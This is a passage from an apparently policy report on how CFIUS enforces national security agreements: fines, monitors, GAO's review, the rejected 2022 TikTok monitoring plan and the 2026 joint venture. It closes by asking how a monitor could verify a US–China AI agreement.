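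The most likely explanation is that the FCC used the name "Team Telecom" in two senses. Liberty applied to the FCC in November 2019, when Team Telecom was still informal. According to a footnote in the 2024 order, the FCC sent the application to the individual security agencies because it predated the formal committee, established in April 2020. Marlink applied in 2021 and went through the committee. If so, Marlink's is the first settlement over an agreement made with the committee in its present form. This is an inference, because the 2026 announcement does not mention Liberty. The announcement also credits a referral from the Justice Department, whereas the Liberty inquiry began with the company's report to the FCC.

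Two other settlements from 2024 concerned companies that had avoided a review, so they do not affect the claim. WBK (2024), a law firm's newsletter, reports that Puerto Rico Telephone Company and LATAM Telecommunications began building landing stations for undersea cables in Colombia and Costa Rica before Team Telecom had looked at the projects. Each paid $1 million, several times what Liberty or Marlink paid for breaking promises made after a review.

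Marlink was the first company to settle over an agreement with the formal committee, but the government had already penalized China Telecom Americas much more harshly for breaking its promises to the informal one. The FCC revoked that company's authorizations, relying partly on violations of the 2007 letter. White & Case contrasts Marlink's settlement with the FCC's older practice of revoking licenses in severe cases.

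## What happens when a company breaks the agreement

The FCC can punish a carrier by revoking its license, but most companies with CFIUS agreements hold no license that the committee could take away. CFIUS relies instead on fines, repair plans and its power to reopen a deal it has approved. It imposed two fines before 2023 and at least seven in 2023 and 2024, and disclosed none for 2025.

### From a report to a penalty

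The company's security officer must report suspected violations to the monitoring agencies, and so must an outside monitor if the agreement requires one. The agencies also find violations on site visits. The law firm McCarter & English's *CFIUS Issues Enforcement and Penalty Guidelines* lists public information and tips from other parts of the government as other sources.

If a monitor reported that engineers abroad could open a restricted database, the agencies would gather information from the company, the monitor and other government offices to decide whether this broke the agreement and how serious it was. At any point they could send the company a letter setting out the facts and saying whether they planned further action. Outside auditors can also investigate after a breach. Defense Department officials told GAO that after one serious violation, they asked the company to preserve its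 records and had it bring in a third-party auditor to measure the damage.

The agencies usually try to fix a breach before they consider punishing the company. They can agree on a remediation plan with the company without asking the rest of the committee, and a company that breaks the plan risks a further penalty. They may close a minor case with a letter that records the violation but imposes no fine. CFIUS generally reserves these letters for first-time, accidental breaches with little potential for harm, and it can count them against the company later. Some of the breaches do not sound trivial. One company transferred assets to a foreign-controlled firm in violation of a CFIUS order, and another failed to keep outsiders away from restricted intellectual property.

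Every CFIUS member must agree to a fine. The committee then sends the company a notice describing the misconduct and the proposed sum. Bloomberg Law's *CFIUS Enforcement Guidelines Signal Need for Tailored Compliance* explains that under the 2022 guidelines, the company had 15 days to ask for reconsideration and CFIUS had another 15 to decide. The Treasury has since lengthened both periods to 20 business days. The committee weighs the harm to national security, whether the company acted deliberately, how senior the people involved were, and whether the company came forward voluntarily.

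CFIUS can also ask a court for an injunction or require a company to submit its deals for review for up to five years. Its most serious remedy is to withdraw the safe harbor and reopen its review of the original transaction. That could end in new conditions or a presidential order to sell the business.

### Nine known penalties

| Year | Breach | Penalty | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
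| 2018 | Repeated breaches, including missing security policies and inadequate reports to CFIUS | $1 million | Not stated |
| 2019 | Failure to restrict and monitor access to protected data under an interim order | $750,000 | Not stated |
| 2023 | Missed deadline for selling the foreign owner's stake | $100,000 | Not stated; the company gave no timely warning |
| 2023 | Missed deadline for selling the foreign owner's stake, in another case | $200,000 | Not stated; the company gave no timely warning |
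| 2023 | Two failures to keep a statement of foreign ownership on a website | $990,000 | Not stated; the company did not report itself |
| 2024 | Removal of all independent directors, which left the security director's post empty | $8.5 million | Not stated |
| 2024 | Five false statements in a filing, including forged documents | $1.25 million | CFIUS's own investigation |
| 2024 | T-Mobile's failure to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and to report some incidents promptly | $60 million | Not stated |
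| 2024 | Failure to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary | $18 million, part of which CFIUS may waive | Not stated |

CFIUS does not credit an outside monitor or auditor with discovering any of these violations. Its descriptions are only a paragraph long, so monitors may have found some of them without being mentioned. But there is no proof in the public record that outside monitors or auditors catch serious breaches, which is a significant gap in the case for copying the model. Several of the violations were easy to see from outside. Anyone could have noticed the missing statement on the website, and the agencies could tell without a monitor that a deadline for a sale had passed.

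The T-Mobile case was harder to detect because the violations happened inside the company's systems. T-Mobile, whose largest shareholder is Germany's Deutsche Telekom, signed its agreement in 2018 as a condition of merging with Sprint, another American carrier. The violations lasted from August 2020, four months after the merger closed, until June 2021. T-Mobile said technical problems had affected a few law enforcement requests for information, according to BNN Bloomberg's *US Watchdog Cfius Discloses $60 Million Fine Against T-Mobile* (2024), but CFIUS concluded that the violations had harmed national security.

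The committee did not issue its notice of penalty until 2023 and settled the case in 2024, about three years after the violations ended. That August, CFIUS for the first time named a company it had fined, according to Export Compliance Daily's *CFIUS Publishes Enforcement Details, Including $60M Fine of T-Mobile* (2024). The law requires CFIUS to keep most case information confidential, but T-Mobile had already disclosed its agreement. Other companies usually pay anonymously, so their customers never learn of the breach and the fine does less to deter other violations.

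In the $8.5 million case, the company's majority shareholders arranged the removal of every independent director. This left nobody to carry out the security director's duties and made the board's security committee unable to function. A veto over dismissals, like the one in the TikTok draft, makes such a removal a breach but cannot physically prevent it, so the agencies still need someone outside the owners' control to report it.

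The amounts companies paid do not follow an obvious scale. The company that twice left a statement off its website paid almost ten times as much as one of the companies that kept a foreign owner past its deadline. CFIUS was more lenient with the company that missed its deadline because it was small and finding a buyer during the pandemic was difficult. It treated the website case more severely because managers were involved, the company had not reported itself, and it lacked compliance procedures and training.

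### The maximum fine

For most of this period, according to the law firm Cooley's *As CFIUS Announces Significant Penalties, Companies and Investors Confront a Shift* (2024), the maximum fine for each violation of an agreement was $250,000 or the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. T-Mobile's merger was worth about $26 billion, so its $60 million fine was roughly a quarter of one percent of the maximum for a single violation.

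In November 2024 the Treasury raised the fixed amount from $250,000 to $5 million. The maximum fine for breaking an agreement is now the greatest of $5 million, the value of the transaction, and the value of the offender's stake in the American business. The change matters most for small investments, where a $250,000 fine might have cost less than complying. The maximum can also rise if the business has grown since the deal, so a company that bought a start-up for $3 million could be fined up to $500 million if its stake was worth that much when it broke the agreement.

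Fines remain rare. Three of the four penalties in 2024 were for breaking agreements, when CFIUS was monitoring about 240 agreements and conditions, so there was roughly one such fine for every 80 monitored. The true number of penalties may be slightly higher, because Export Compliance Daily counted four in 2023 and National Law Review counted five in 2024, one more in each year than CFIUS describes on its website.

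The committee disclosed no fines for 2025. Its agencies found noncompliance on several site visits that year but reported no resulting penalties, according to the law firm Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Companies may have complied better, or the breaches may have been minor. But the agencies made only about half as many visits as in 2024, so they had fewer chances to find serious breaches.

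### GAO's review of the agencies

GAO's 2024 review helps explain why enforcement was slow. Between September 2022 and January 2024, its auditors interviewed officials at the Treasury and the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Justice, and studied their procedures and staffing. They also read 19 security agreements, eight of which required the company to hire at least one outside monitor or auditor. GAO warns that the sample does not represent all agreements, but it is the best public indication of how common this requirement is.

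The agencies had too few people for the work. The Defense Department wanted each case officer to handle no more than 15 agreements, but the average load was about 27. Treasury officials thought they should visit most companies at least once a year, but for many agreements they managed a visit only about every three years. The Energy Department sometimes declined to lead monitoring of agreements in its own field because it lacked the resources. Hiring was also slow because new staff needed security clearances.

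These shortages can weaken an agreement even when the company has done nothing wrong. Defense officials told GAO that agencies often have a fixed period to review a company's nominees and policies, and lose the chance to reject them if they miss the deadline. The TikTok draft had the same weakness because it treated silence as approval.

Coordination was also poor. Congress requires a compliance plan for every agreement, but Homeland Security officials said they did not write separate plans because the agreements and the department's internal guidance were enough. Justice Department officials believed that the Treasury kept the plans for the whole committee. The Treasury also could not easily count violations, because the agencies recorded them differently and one incident might amount to several breaches or none.

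CFIUS had no written process for deciding on a fine. Its published guidelines for companies described what it would consider, but not how the agencies should settle disagreements, how long each step should take or whose approval they needed. Officials said this delayed enforcement and used up staff time. Because every member must agree to a penalty, one department with doubts can delay a case that the others consider clear.

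The Treasury accepted all five of GAO's recommendations. By June 2025 it had carried out three, by setting objectives and target caseloads for its monitoring staff, adopting committee-wide procedures for ending or changing agreements, and starting regular meetings with the other agencies about staffing. GAO still listed the other two as open. The Treasury had drafted enforcement procedures, but the committee had not yet agreed to them, and the Treasury was still reassessing how many people it needed.

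The agencies disagreed about how much to rely on outside monitors. Treasury officials told GAO that hiring more staff would let CFIUS use monitors less. Defense officials thought the whole committee should make that choice.

### Agreements that outlive their purpose

Companies often complain that the government monitors them for too long. CFIUS agreements generally have no end date, so a company may have to keep paying a monitor, a security officer and an auditor after the original risk has shrunk, for example because the foreign owner has sold its shares or the American business has stopped making the product that worried officials.

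The law requires the Treasury and the lead agency to review each agreement periodically and to end or change it when the threat no longer justifies it. At the time of GAO's review, officials said it was unclear what evidence they needed to do so, and a request to terminate typically took many months. In February 2025 the Treasury reported that the committee had agreed to consider every two years whether to end each agreement.

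Ending old agreements makes sense for security as well as commercial reasons. An officer who no longer has to monitor a discontinued product can spend more time on a company that handles sensitive data. Treasury officials told GAO that most violations happen early, while a company is still putting its new procedures in place. That suggests the agencies could relax oversight of companies with a long record of compliance. However, the agencies may find fewer violations under older agreements because they check them less often.

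The White House's *America First Investment Policy* (2025) goes further than removing old agreements by favoring measures with an end date over "perpetual and expensive compliance obligations" in new ones. This works well for some risks. GAO describes one agreement that required a company to replace certain software while a third-party monitor inspected the work on site. Once the company has removed the old software, the monitor can verify the result and leave.

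An agreement that ends once a company has built a separate network works less well when the danger lasts as long as the foreign ownership. The company has to keep unauthorized people out of that network every day, and after the agreement ends, nobody outside the company will check whether an engineer has reconnected the two systems. NYU's *President Trump Issues “America First Investment Policy” Presidential Memorandum* raises the possibility that the policy will affect CFIUS's practice of requiring periodic third-party audits, which are the main check on this kind of gradual lapse.

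The policy may not benefit Chinese investors. Its criticism of open-ended agreements refers specifically to investors from "foreign adversary countries", and it also directs officials to use every legal tool to keep investors linked to China out of strategic industries. For those investors, the likely alternative to a burdensome agreement is often a rejected deal.

So far, practice has changed less than the policy. Dechert observes that CFIUS adopted conditions for 25 notices in 2025, the same number as in 2024. The conditions CFIUS lists for 2025 still include continuing obligations, such as restricted access, segregated networks and independent audits. The number of active agreements and conditions fell by only eight. Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, another law firm's analysis, attributes the lower figures partly to lapses in government funding but also finds them consistent with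 the new policy. The Treasury's more recent changes, such as a portal for consultations before filing and a published list of risk categories, may help companies anticipate conditions but do not limit how long the conditions last.

### The temporary stop

The 2022 TikTok draft would have let the agencies order a "temporary stop", which would have suspended TikTok in the United States and was a much stronger sanction than a fine. Oracle would have had a separate power to suspend access over unsafe code, but the security committee of TikTok's American subsidiary could have blocked that suspension.

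The agencies could have ordered a stop only for the kinds of noncompliance listed in the draft, not whenever they thought TikTok had become dangerous. According to Simkins, TikTok's expert, they could have done so if ByteDance had refused to hand over its source code.

TikTok called the temporary stop an unprecedented "kill switch", which is a fair description compared with CFIUS's usual remedies. Reopening a deal can take 90 days of review and investigation, after which the President has 15 days to decide. An injunction requires a judge. Under the draft, the agencies could have acted without a new review or a court order, and ByteDance would have immediately started losing American users and advertising.

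The government thought the triggers were too narrow. Suspending the app only for specified violations could not have dealt with conduct that broke no rule, such as an authorized employee's choice of which videos to promote. The agencies would also have had to discover a violation before responding. If someone had secretly copied Americans' data to China, suspending the app a month later would have prevented further copying but not recovered the data.

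Both descriptions are accurate, because TikTok was describing how severe the sanction was and the government was describing how rarely officials could impose it. Allowing the sanction in more circumstances would have eased the government's concern but made the agreement less valuable to ByteDance. A company has little reason to spend billions of dollars on compliance if officials can close its service while it obeys every rule.

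### Why companies accept the penalties

The government can impose these sanctions because it controls access to the American market. A foreign owner can keep an American business only if the government permits it, or at least doesn't intervene. American courts can also reach the company's offices, servers and bank accounts. This is why a company will sign an agreement that lets officials choose its security officer, and will pay for a monitor that reports on it.

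The threat of losing the business matters more than most of the fines. T-Mobile takes in around $80 billion a year, so its $60 million fine was less than a day's revenue. In the $18 million case, the foreign buyer also agreed to give up its interest in the subsidiary holding the sensitive assets. The President can force a sale even after a deal has closed. In 2025, he ordered the Chinese-owned firm Suirui to give up Jupiter Systems, an American company it had bought.

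This leverage has limits. Some buyers abandon a deal when the conditions cost more than the business is worth to them. The threat of a shutdown is also less credible against a company that many Americans depend on. Closing T-Mobile would cut off tens of millions of phone customers, and temporarily shutting down TikTok would have angered many of its American users. Officials might have tolerated a breach at either company that would have led them to shut down a smaller one. They would have even less leverage over a rival state, because it does not need American permission to run a data center on its own territory.

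## Why the United States rejected the monitored TikTok plan and what replaced it

Officials concluded that only a change of ownership would protect the country, so the government demanded that ByteDance sell TikTok. It could instead have used its power over the American market to hold ByteDance to an unusually intrusive monitoring agreement, which officials had discussed with TikTok and Oracle for more than two years. By TikTok's count, the two sides held at least 14 meetings or calls in 2021 and 2022, and CFIUS asked questions in 15 email exchanges.

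### The government's objections

The government defended that conclusion after TikTok sued in 2024. The federal appeals court in Washington summarized the reasons in its opinion of December 6, 2024, which is reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's joint appendix.

Officials objected that some of Americans' data would still reach China. The draft agreement let ByteDance receive data in the Excepted and Public tiers, so even perfect compliance would not have prevented this. ByteDance executives would also have continued to direct TikTok's American operations, and TikTok's own witnesses said that ByteDance would "remain completely in control of developing the Source Code". ByteDance would still have designed the recommendation engine, even though it would have run on Oracle's servers.

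Officials also said they lacked the visibility and resources to monitor compliance, and therefore could not deter violations. Although the plan included many inspectors, much of the daily work would have fallen to TikTok US Data Security, and the government predicted that the subsidiary's staff would give in to ByteDance even if they knew the pressure came from Beijing. GAO's finding that the agencies already had too few people to oversee existing agreements supports the complaint about resources.

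Finally, officials said the plan would have relied on the government "trusting ByteDance" to comply. Inspectors can reduce the trust an agreement needs, but ByteDance would still have written the code, and only ByteDance would have known for certain whether it had handed over every old copy of Americans' data. An official who assumed the company would cheat whenever it could get away with it had good reason to reject the draft.

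The government admitted it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw, but said that ByteDance and TikTok had censored content outside China at Beijing's demand. The judges found it "striking" that TikTok never squarely denied manipulating content at China's direction.

### The 2024 law and TikTok's reply

President Biden signed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act on April 24, 2024. The law named ByteDance and TikTok, but its ban applied to the app stores and hosting companies they depended on. From January 19, 2025, those companies could not distribute, update or host TikTok in the United States.

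ByteDance could lift the ban through a "qualified divestiture", a sale that the President determined met two conditions. First, TikTok could no longer be under a foreign adversary's control. The law counted a stake of 20 percent or more held by owners based in an adversary country as control. Second, the sale had to rule out any "operational relationship" between the American business and ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm and agreements to share data.

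TikTok argued that the law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The appeals court assumed, without deciding, that the strictest constitutional test applied. Under that test, the law would fail if a less restrictive measure could protect national security equally or almost equally well. TikTok offered the 2022 draft as that measure, so the judges had to compare monitoring with a sale.

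TikTok's experts answered each objection. They said TikTok would anonymize data before sending it abroad, and Oracle could speed up its code review with standard industry methods. The subsidiary would be separate from ByteDance, they added, and the government would approve its key managers. If TikTok ran unreviewed code or broke the rules for Protected Data, officials could impose the temporary stop.

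The court treated these as disagreements of judgment rather than fact. The government accepted that TikTok would anonymize data, for example, but thought ByteDance could get around the protection. It knew Oracle would review the code but doubted the review would be good enough. The judges wrote that even if they settled every factual dispute in TikTok's favor, "the result would be the same". To rule for TikTok, they would have had to override the government's assessment of the risk, which they considered improper on a question of national security.

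The court therefore deferred to officials who expected monitoring to fail, without itself finding that it would. It held no trial and relied on written declarations and legal argument. When it compared the draft agreement with a sale, it discussed anonymization, Oracle's code review, the subsidiary's independence and the temporary stop, but not the third-party monitor, which was the part of the plan that best answered the complaint about visibility.

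The judges also objected that, under the draft, American officials would have overseen the daily operations of a major communications platform and could have switched it off, which "would raise its own set of First Amendment questions". A sale would avoid this problem. The objection applies to social media and other businesses that carry speech, but has much less force against an agreement about a chip factory.

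The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, 2025, two days before the ban took effect, as Werner (2024) notes in an update to *TikTok Files Lawsuit Challenging American Divestment Bill*. The unanimous, unsigned opinion relied on the danger that China could collect Americans' data through TikTok, so the justices did not need to decide whether the fear of manipulated content would have been enough. They gave the government wide latitude to choose a sale over narrower measures such as the draft agreement, and did not decide whether oversight by Oracle or a monitor would have worked.

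### A year without enforcement

The ban took effect on January 19, 2025, but the government did not enforce it. President Trump took office the next day and ordered the first of several delays. The law allowed only one 90-day extension, and Fortune (2025) reports that he kept extending the deadline "without a clear legal basis". It also reports that a deal was close in April until China withdrew over new American tariffs.

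On September 25, 2025, Trump declared in *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (2025) that a proposed joint venture would be a qualified divestiture once the parties had signed the contracts to carry it out. His order gave them another 120 days, and they closed the deal on January 22, 2026, one day before the deadline.

### Who owns and runs the joint venture

The American private equity firm Silver Lake posted a copy of the venture's founding announcement, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, which describes the venture's structure. Silver Lake, Oracle and the investment company MGX each own 15 percent. ByteDance owns 19.9 percent, just below the legal limit. Eight other investors share the remaining 35.1 percent, including the family office of the computer maker Michael Dell and affiliates of the investment firms Susquehanna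 and General Atlantic.

The new owners have closer ties to ByteDance than its own stake in the venture suggests. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), affiliates of existing ByteDance investors were to own nearly a third of the venture, which brings the total to about half when combined with ByteDance's own share. An investor with money in both companies may lose money if a strict security decision protects the American business but hurts the parent. These investors are not Chinese officials, however, and owning shares in ByteDance does not oblige them to follow its instructions.

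Trump's order seems to recognize the problem. It calls for CFIUS to make a separate agreement with certain investors to align their "economic incentives" with compliance. The order does not name the investors or explain how the agreement would change their incentives. CFIUS could, for instance, make the investors forfeit profits after a violation.

Most of the venture's seven directors are American. The board includes Shou Chew, who runs TikTok globally, and executives from Oracle, Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi-based MGX. Under the terms the White House announced in 2025, ByteDance chooses one director and has no seat on the security committee. Raul Fernandez, the chief executive of the technology services company DXC, chairs that committee.

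Adam Presser, the venture's chief executive, and Will Farrell, its chief security officer, had both worked at TikTok US Data Security, and both gave declarations for TikTok in the 2024 court case. The venture says it was built on that subsidiary. Keeping experienced staff makes sense because they know the systems, but these are largely the people the government had predicted would not resist ByteDance.

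ByteDance also kept part of the business through TikTok's global companies, which still run e-commerce, advertising and marketing in the United States and manage the American app's connections to the rest of the world. The venture controls American users' data, the security of the app and the rules on which posts to remove. Its safeguards also cover ByteDance's video editor CapCut and the lifestyle app Lemon8.

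### The licensed algorithm

The venture licenses its recommendation algorithm from ByteDance, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). Under the plan in the founding announcement, the venture will "retrain, test, and update" the algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud. The announcement does not mention the license.

TikTok's engine collects candidate videos for each user, then scores and ranks them with machine-learning models trained on records of what people watched. Retraining the models on American records would remove a bias that came from foreign or manipulated data, but not a rule written into the surrounding code. If the licensed software dropped videos about a protest before the scoring began, those videos would never reach the retrained models.

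The venture therefore also has to inspect the code. It says it will review and validate source code continuously with help from Oracle, its "Trusted Security Partner". An internal TikTok memo from December 2025, which Axios also obtained, makes Oracle responsible for auditing whether the venture meets its "National Security Terms". Oracle may thus help with a code review and later judge whether the venture did it properly, which would be a conflict of interest even if Oracle owned no shares in the venture.

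FDD, a Washington research institute that supported the government in the court case, argues in *Newly Signed Deal Offers Pathway for Chinese Company ByteDance* (2026) that the license probably breaks the 2024 law. It says ByteDance will keep control of the source code and could still use it to manipulate content. It also notes that retraining the algorithm on American data is not a new safeguard, because TikTok had already done this before the sale.

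The White House says that the venture, not ByteDance, operates the algorithm. That argument is strongest if ByteDance handed over one copy and had no further involvement. If ByteDance keeps sending new versions, it is much harder to claim that the two companies do not cooperate on the algorithm. The venture's promise of continuous code review and a "global TikTok experience" suggests that code still arrives from abroad, but the license is not public. The order also requires "intense monitoring" of the algorithm, and an article in Lawfare questions why this is needed if ByteDance no longer has any part in operating it.

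### Whether anyone outside the venture can enforce its promises

Trump's order refers to a Framework Agreement with security terms and makes the Attorney General the government's representative under it. The venture and its security partners give the Attorney General whatever information the agreement requires, and the partners may also talk to other officials, whereas Project Texas had no such channel.

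The public cannot tell what the agreement requires Oracle to report or how quickly. The law firm Thompson Hine noted after the order that the parties had not published the agreement. According to PolitiFact, the law does not require them to publish it, and the Treasury secretary described the deal as "between two private parties". That description is hard to reconcile with the order, which gives the Attorney General a formal role.

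The CFIUS agreement is even less clear. Trump made the agreement a condition for lifting his 2020 order, which required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American assets, and authorized the Attorney General to verify compliance with the agreement. CFIUS has not publicly confirmed that it signed. If it did, the agreement binds certain investors, but may not give officials the detailed rights over staff, code and data that the 2022 draft would have given them.

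The venture has not announced a third-party monitor either, though it hires outside cybersecurity experts to audit and certify its program against published standards, including ISO 27001, which is widely used for managing information security. Certification can show that a company controls passwords and responds to incidents in an orderly way, but it is not designed to find a hidden instruction in a recommendation engine. No publicly known term gives the government a veto over the choice of auditor.

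### Markey's questions

Senator Markey wrote to the venture and to Oracle on the same day in May 2026. He had opposed the 2024 law as rushed, but he thought the security risk was real. Markey (2026) calls the safeguards "vague" and argues that the license is the kind of continuing relationship Congress wanted to end.

He requested a copy of the license and asked whether ByteDance had transferred the code once or would keep overseeing it. He also asked which models the venture would retrain, on what data and by when, and what information would flow back to ByteDance. Four months after the deal closed, the venture had published no timetable for the retraining or the code review.

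Markey describes how ByteDance could exploit the arrangement by hiding a harmful change to the algorithm in an urgent security fix. The venture would then have to either release the fix without inspecting it or leave users exposed during the inspection. The danger is real but probably smaller than he suggests, because most security fixes are short enough for engineers to check quickly, and a very long one would be suspicious. A rule about who can release an unreviewed fix, and how soon someone must inspect it afterward, would reduce the risk further, but the venture has not said whether it has one.

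In his letter to Oracle, which had refused to brief his staff, Markey wrote that he needed details of its duties to judge whether the deal's safeguards were "meaningful or merely cosmetic". He gave both companies until June 18 to answer. Neither appears to have published a reply.

### Permission to use TikTok on government phones

The administration reached a much more favorable verdict. In 2022 Congress banned TikTok from federal devices, along with any successor from ByteDance or "an entity owned by ByteDance Limited". The White House asked the Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, whether the ban still applied.

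The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act*, dated July 16, 2026, concluded that a 19.9 percent stake does not count as ownership under the 2022 law, because "owned" means a controlling stake. The office's lawyers argued that people do not normally say a minority shareholder owns a company. They also pointed to the 20 percent threshold in the 2024 law, and reasoned that a shareholder without control could not make the venture hand over data.

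The office also concluded that ByteDance had not "developed" the app, because the venture was retraining and updating the algorithm, which the office called the most critical part of the software. This is the weakest step in the opinion, because retraining changes what a model has learned, but the program that runs the model may still be the one ByteDance's engineers wrote. The opinion does not discuss the license.

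The office relied on a March 6 letter from the venture's general counsel for its facts about the safeguards. The letter said that ByteDance's staff could not directly access the protected American data and that outside experts audited the security program. Legal advisers often work from facts that others give them, but here the main evidence of safety came from the company under suspicion, and the lawyers cited no government inspection or monitor's report. They acknowledged that different facts could call their reading of the law into question.

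In August, the White House budget director acted on the opinion by withdrawing the 2023 instructions that had put the ban into effect (Vought, 2026, *Rescission of M-23-13*). His memo, which is a few sentences long and gives no reason except the opinion, told agencies that employees could use TikTok on government devices, though agencies may still refuse to allow it. *TikTok ban lifted from US government devices* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Trump has credited TikTok with helping him win the 2024 election, which gives his critics another reason to doubt that the decision was purely about security.

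Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* argues that the app is plainly a successor to the banned one, since users never had to download a new version. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at a privacy group, saw "very little benefit for very high risk" (EPIC, *TikTok can be on government phones. Managing it comes next*, 2026).

No court has decided whether the venture satisfies the 2024 law. Two software engineers who own shares in TikTok's competitors challenged it in March 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, and a former ByteDance employee later joined them. They allege that the two companies still share software, AI models and staff, and that ByteDance still receives aggregated data about Americans. The government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs sued too late and lacked standing,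 so it has not yet had to defend the license. The case was still open in mid-November.

### How the venture compares with the 2022 draft

Fortune (2026) wrote that the venture "looks a lot like" the plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier. The data storage and much of the technical work are similar, but the ownership is very different and the public protections for the inspectors are weaker.

| Subject | 2022 draft agreement | 2026 joint venture |
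|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the American operation | ByteDance, through subsidiaries | ByteDance 19.9 percent, other investors 80.1 percent |
| Recommendation algorithm | ByteDance develops it | ByteDance licenses it; the venture retrains it |
| Americans' protected data | Oracle's American cloud | Oracle's American cloud |
| Code review | Oracle, then a second inspector | The venture, with Oracle's help |
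| Third-party monitor | Reports to the agencies | None announced |
| Government's powers | Vetoes, inspections, audits and a temporary stop | The Attorney General receives information; other powers are not public |
| Text of the agreement | Public, with redactions | Not public |

The sale addresses the objection about trust better than it addresses the others. ByteDance can no longer use its ownership to appoint or dismiss the people who run American data security. A manager who refuses an improper request from Beijing now answers to a seven-member board, and ByteDance chooses only one of its members. A monitor could not have protected the subsidiary's staff as well, because it can report pressure from an owner but cannot replace the owner.

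The sale does much less about the code. ByteDance still supplies the algorithm, so the venture still faces the problem of inspecting software that another company wrote. The government also has not shown that it can see more than it could have under the draft. Oracle has a channel for sending it information, but the government has not announced anyone to check what Oracle sends. The appeals court favored a sale because the law required a clean break with ByteDance, so its reasoning does not show that a venture with a licensed algorithm is safer than the monitored plan.

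Critics draw opposite lessons from the similarity between the two plans. Bloomberg Law's *Oracle’s Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025) reported the complaint that the new arrangement repeated Project Texas, on which the companies had already spent years and billions of dollars. *Five Takeaways From the TikTok Deal* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that the 2022 proposal was probably good enough and that CFIUS should have signed it. ITIF may be too confident in the proposal, since the draft deliberately let some data go to ByteDance. But its criticism of the delay is fair, because TikTok ran for about 41 months between the last draft and the sale without a signed security agreement or a third-party monitor.

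## What changes when the monitor serves rival governments

The monitor in the TikTok draft would have worked for American agencies, on American soil, inside a company those agencies could shut out of the country. An intermediary under an AI treaty would have none of these advantages. Two governments that distrust each other would both have to believe it, and it would do much of its work in countries that could expel its inspectors.

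Rival governments would still need a monitor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a state may refuse to limit its own AI if it cannot trust others to do the same, because acting alone could put it at a strategic disadvantage.

### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by late 2026

President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed limits on AI several times in 2026 without agreeing on a way to check them. They signed nothing after talks in Beijing in May (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September the two governments held their first AI dialogue, and the presidents then met in Washington. The US trade representative said afterward that there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). The two sides did agree to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents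 (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Either government could use such a channel to warn the other of an accident, but not to inspect anything.

On November 19 the presidents met again in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. The presidents also agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI, but neither side explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). This promise would be unusually hard to verify, because an outsider who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether an officer or a program chose the target.

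By early December neither government had published verification terms. Nobody outside the talks knows who the inspectors would be, what they could look at or who would receive their findings.

### How the monitor's position would change

In the TikTok draft, only the American agencies could veto a monitor. Under a treaty, each government would want its own veto. Two vetoes would screen out firms that favor one side, but they could leave the treaty without a monitor, because no higher authority could break a deadlock.

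Dismissal would be just as difficult. The American agencies could have dismissed the TikTok monitor at will. If either rival had that power, a government expecting a bad report could fire the monitor before the report was finished. If both had to consent, neither could act alone to remove a monitor that had come under the other's influence.

The monitor's staff would also be subject to some country's laws. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organizations and citizens to assist state intelligence work and to keep what they know about it secret. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, authorities with a valid order can make an American cloud provider hand over data it stores abroad. A treaty could give the monitor immunity from such demands, as governments already do for many international organizations, but each side would have to trust that the other was not secretly violating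 it.

When a CFIUS monitor reports a breach, the agencies can investigate, fine the company or reopen the deal. No authority has comparable power over two rival great powers. The injured state can protest, retaliate or leave the treaty, but if it leaves, the violator is also freed from the treaty's limits.

False alarms would therefore do more damage. If an intermediary checked 200 data centers every month and wrongly suspected a violation in 1 percent of its checks, it would raise 24 false alarms a year. CFIUS officials could settle most of them with a letter or a phone call, but a government that already expected its rival to cheat might take two or three as proof.

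Treaties usually give members a way to investigate a suspicion before making an accusation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory to resolve a question about compliance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty with commentary, cites this rule as a precedent. Under the draft, the United States and China would also gather their own evidence. It uses language from older arms treaties to protect "national technical means", such as spy satellites, from interference. A government with its own evidence can check what the monitor tells it, although it may not want to reveal how it got that evidence.

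A CFIUS monitor must tell the agencies whatever it learns, and in the TikTok case only ByteDance had secrets to lose. Under a treaty, both governments would worry that an inspector might take home secrets such as the number of chips in a building, the names of military customers and the weak points in the building's security. The monitor would therefore have to keep most of what it learned to itself, which would make its conclusions harder to believe.

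*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists three obstacles to an AI inspectorate that includes China: American and allied fear of Chinese espionage, general antagonism, and Chinese objections to chip export controls. It concludes that an inspectorate of US allies is more likely. Such a body would be easier to set up, but it would give Washington no information about data centers in China.

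| Question | Monitor under the TikTok draft | Treaty intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The company nominates; the agencies may object | Both governments would want a veto |
| Who can dismiss it? | The agencies, at any time | Either government could abuse the power if it held it alone |
| Whose law applies? | American law | The law of each host state and of each inspector's home country |
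| What follows a reported breach? | Repairs, fines or a suspension | Protest, retaliation or withdrawal |
| Who fears a leak? | The company | Both governments and their companies |
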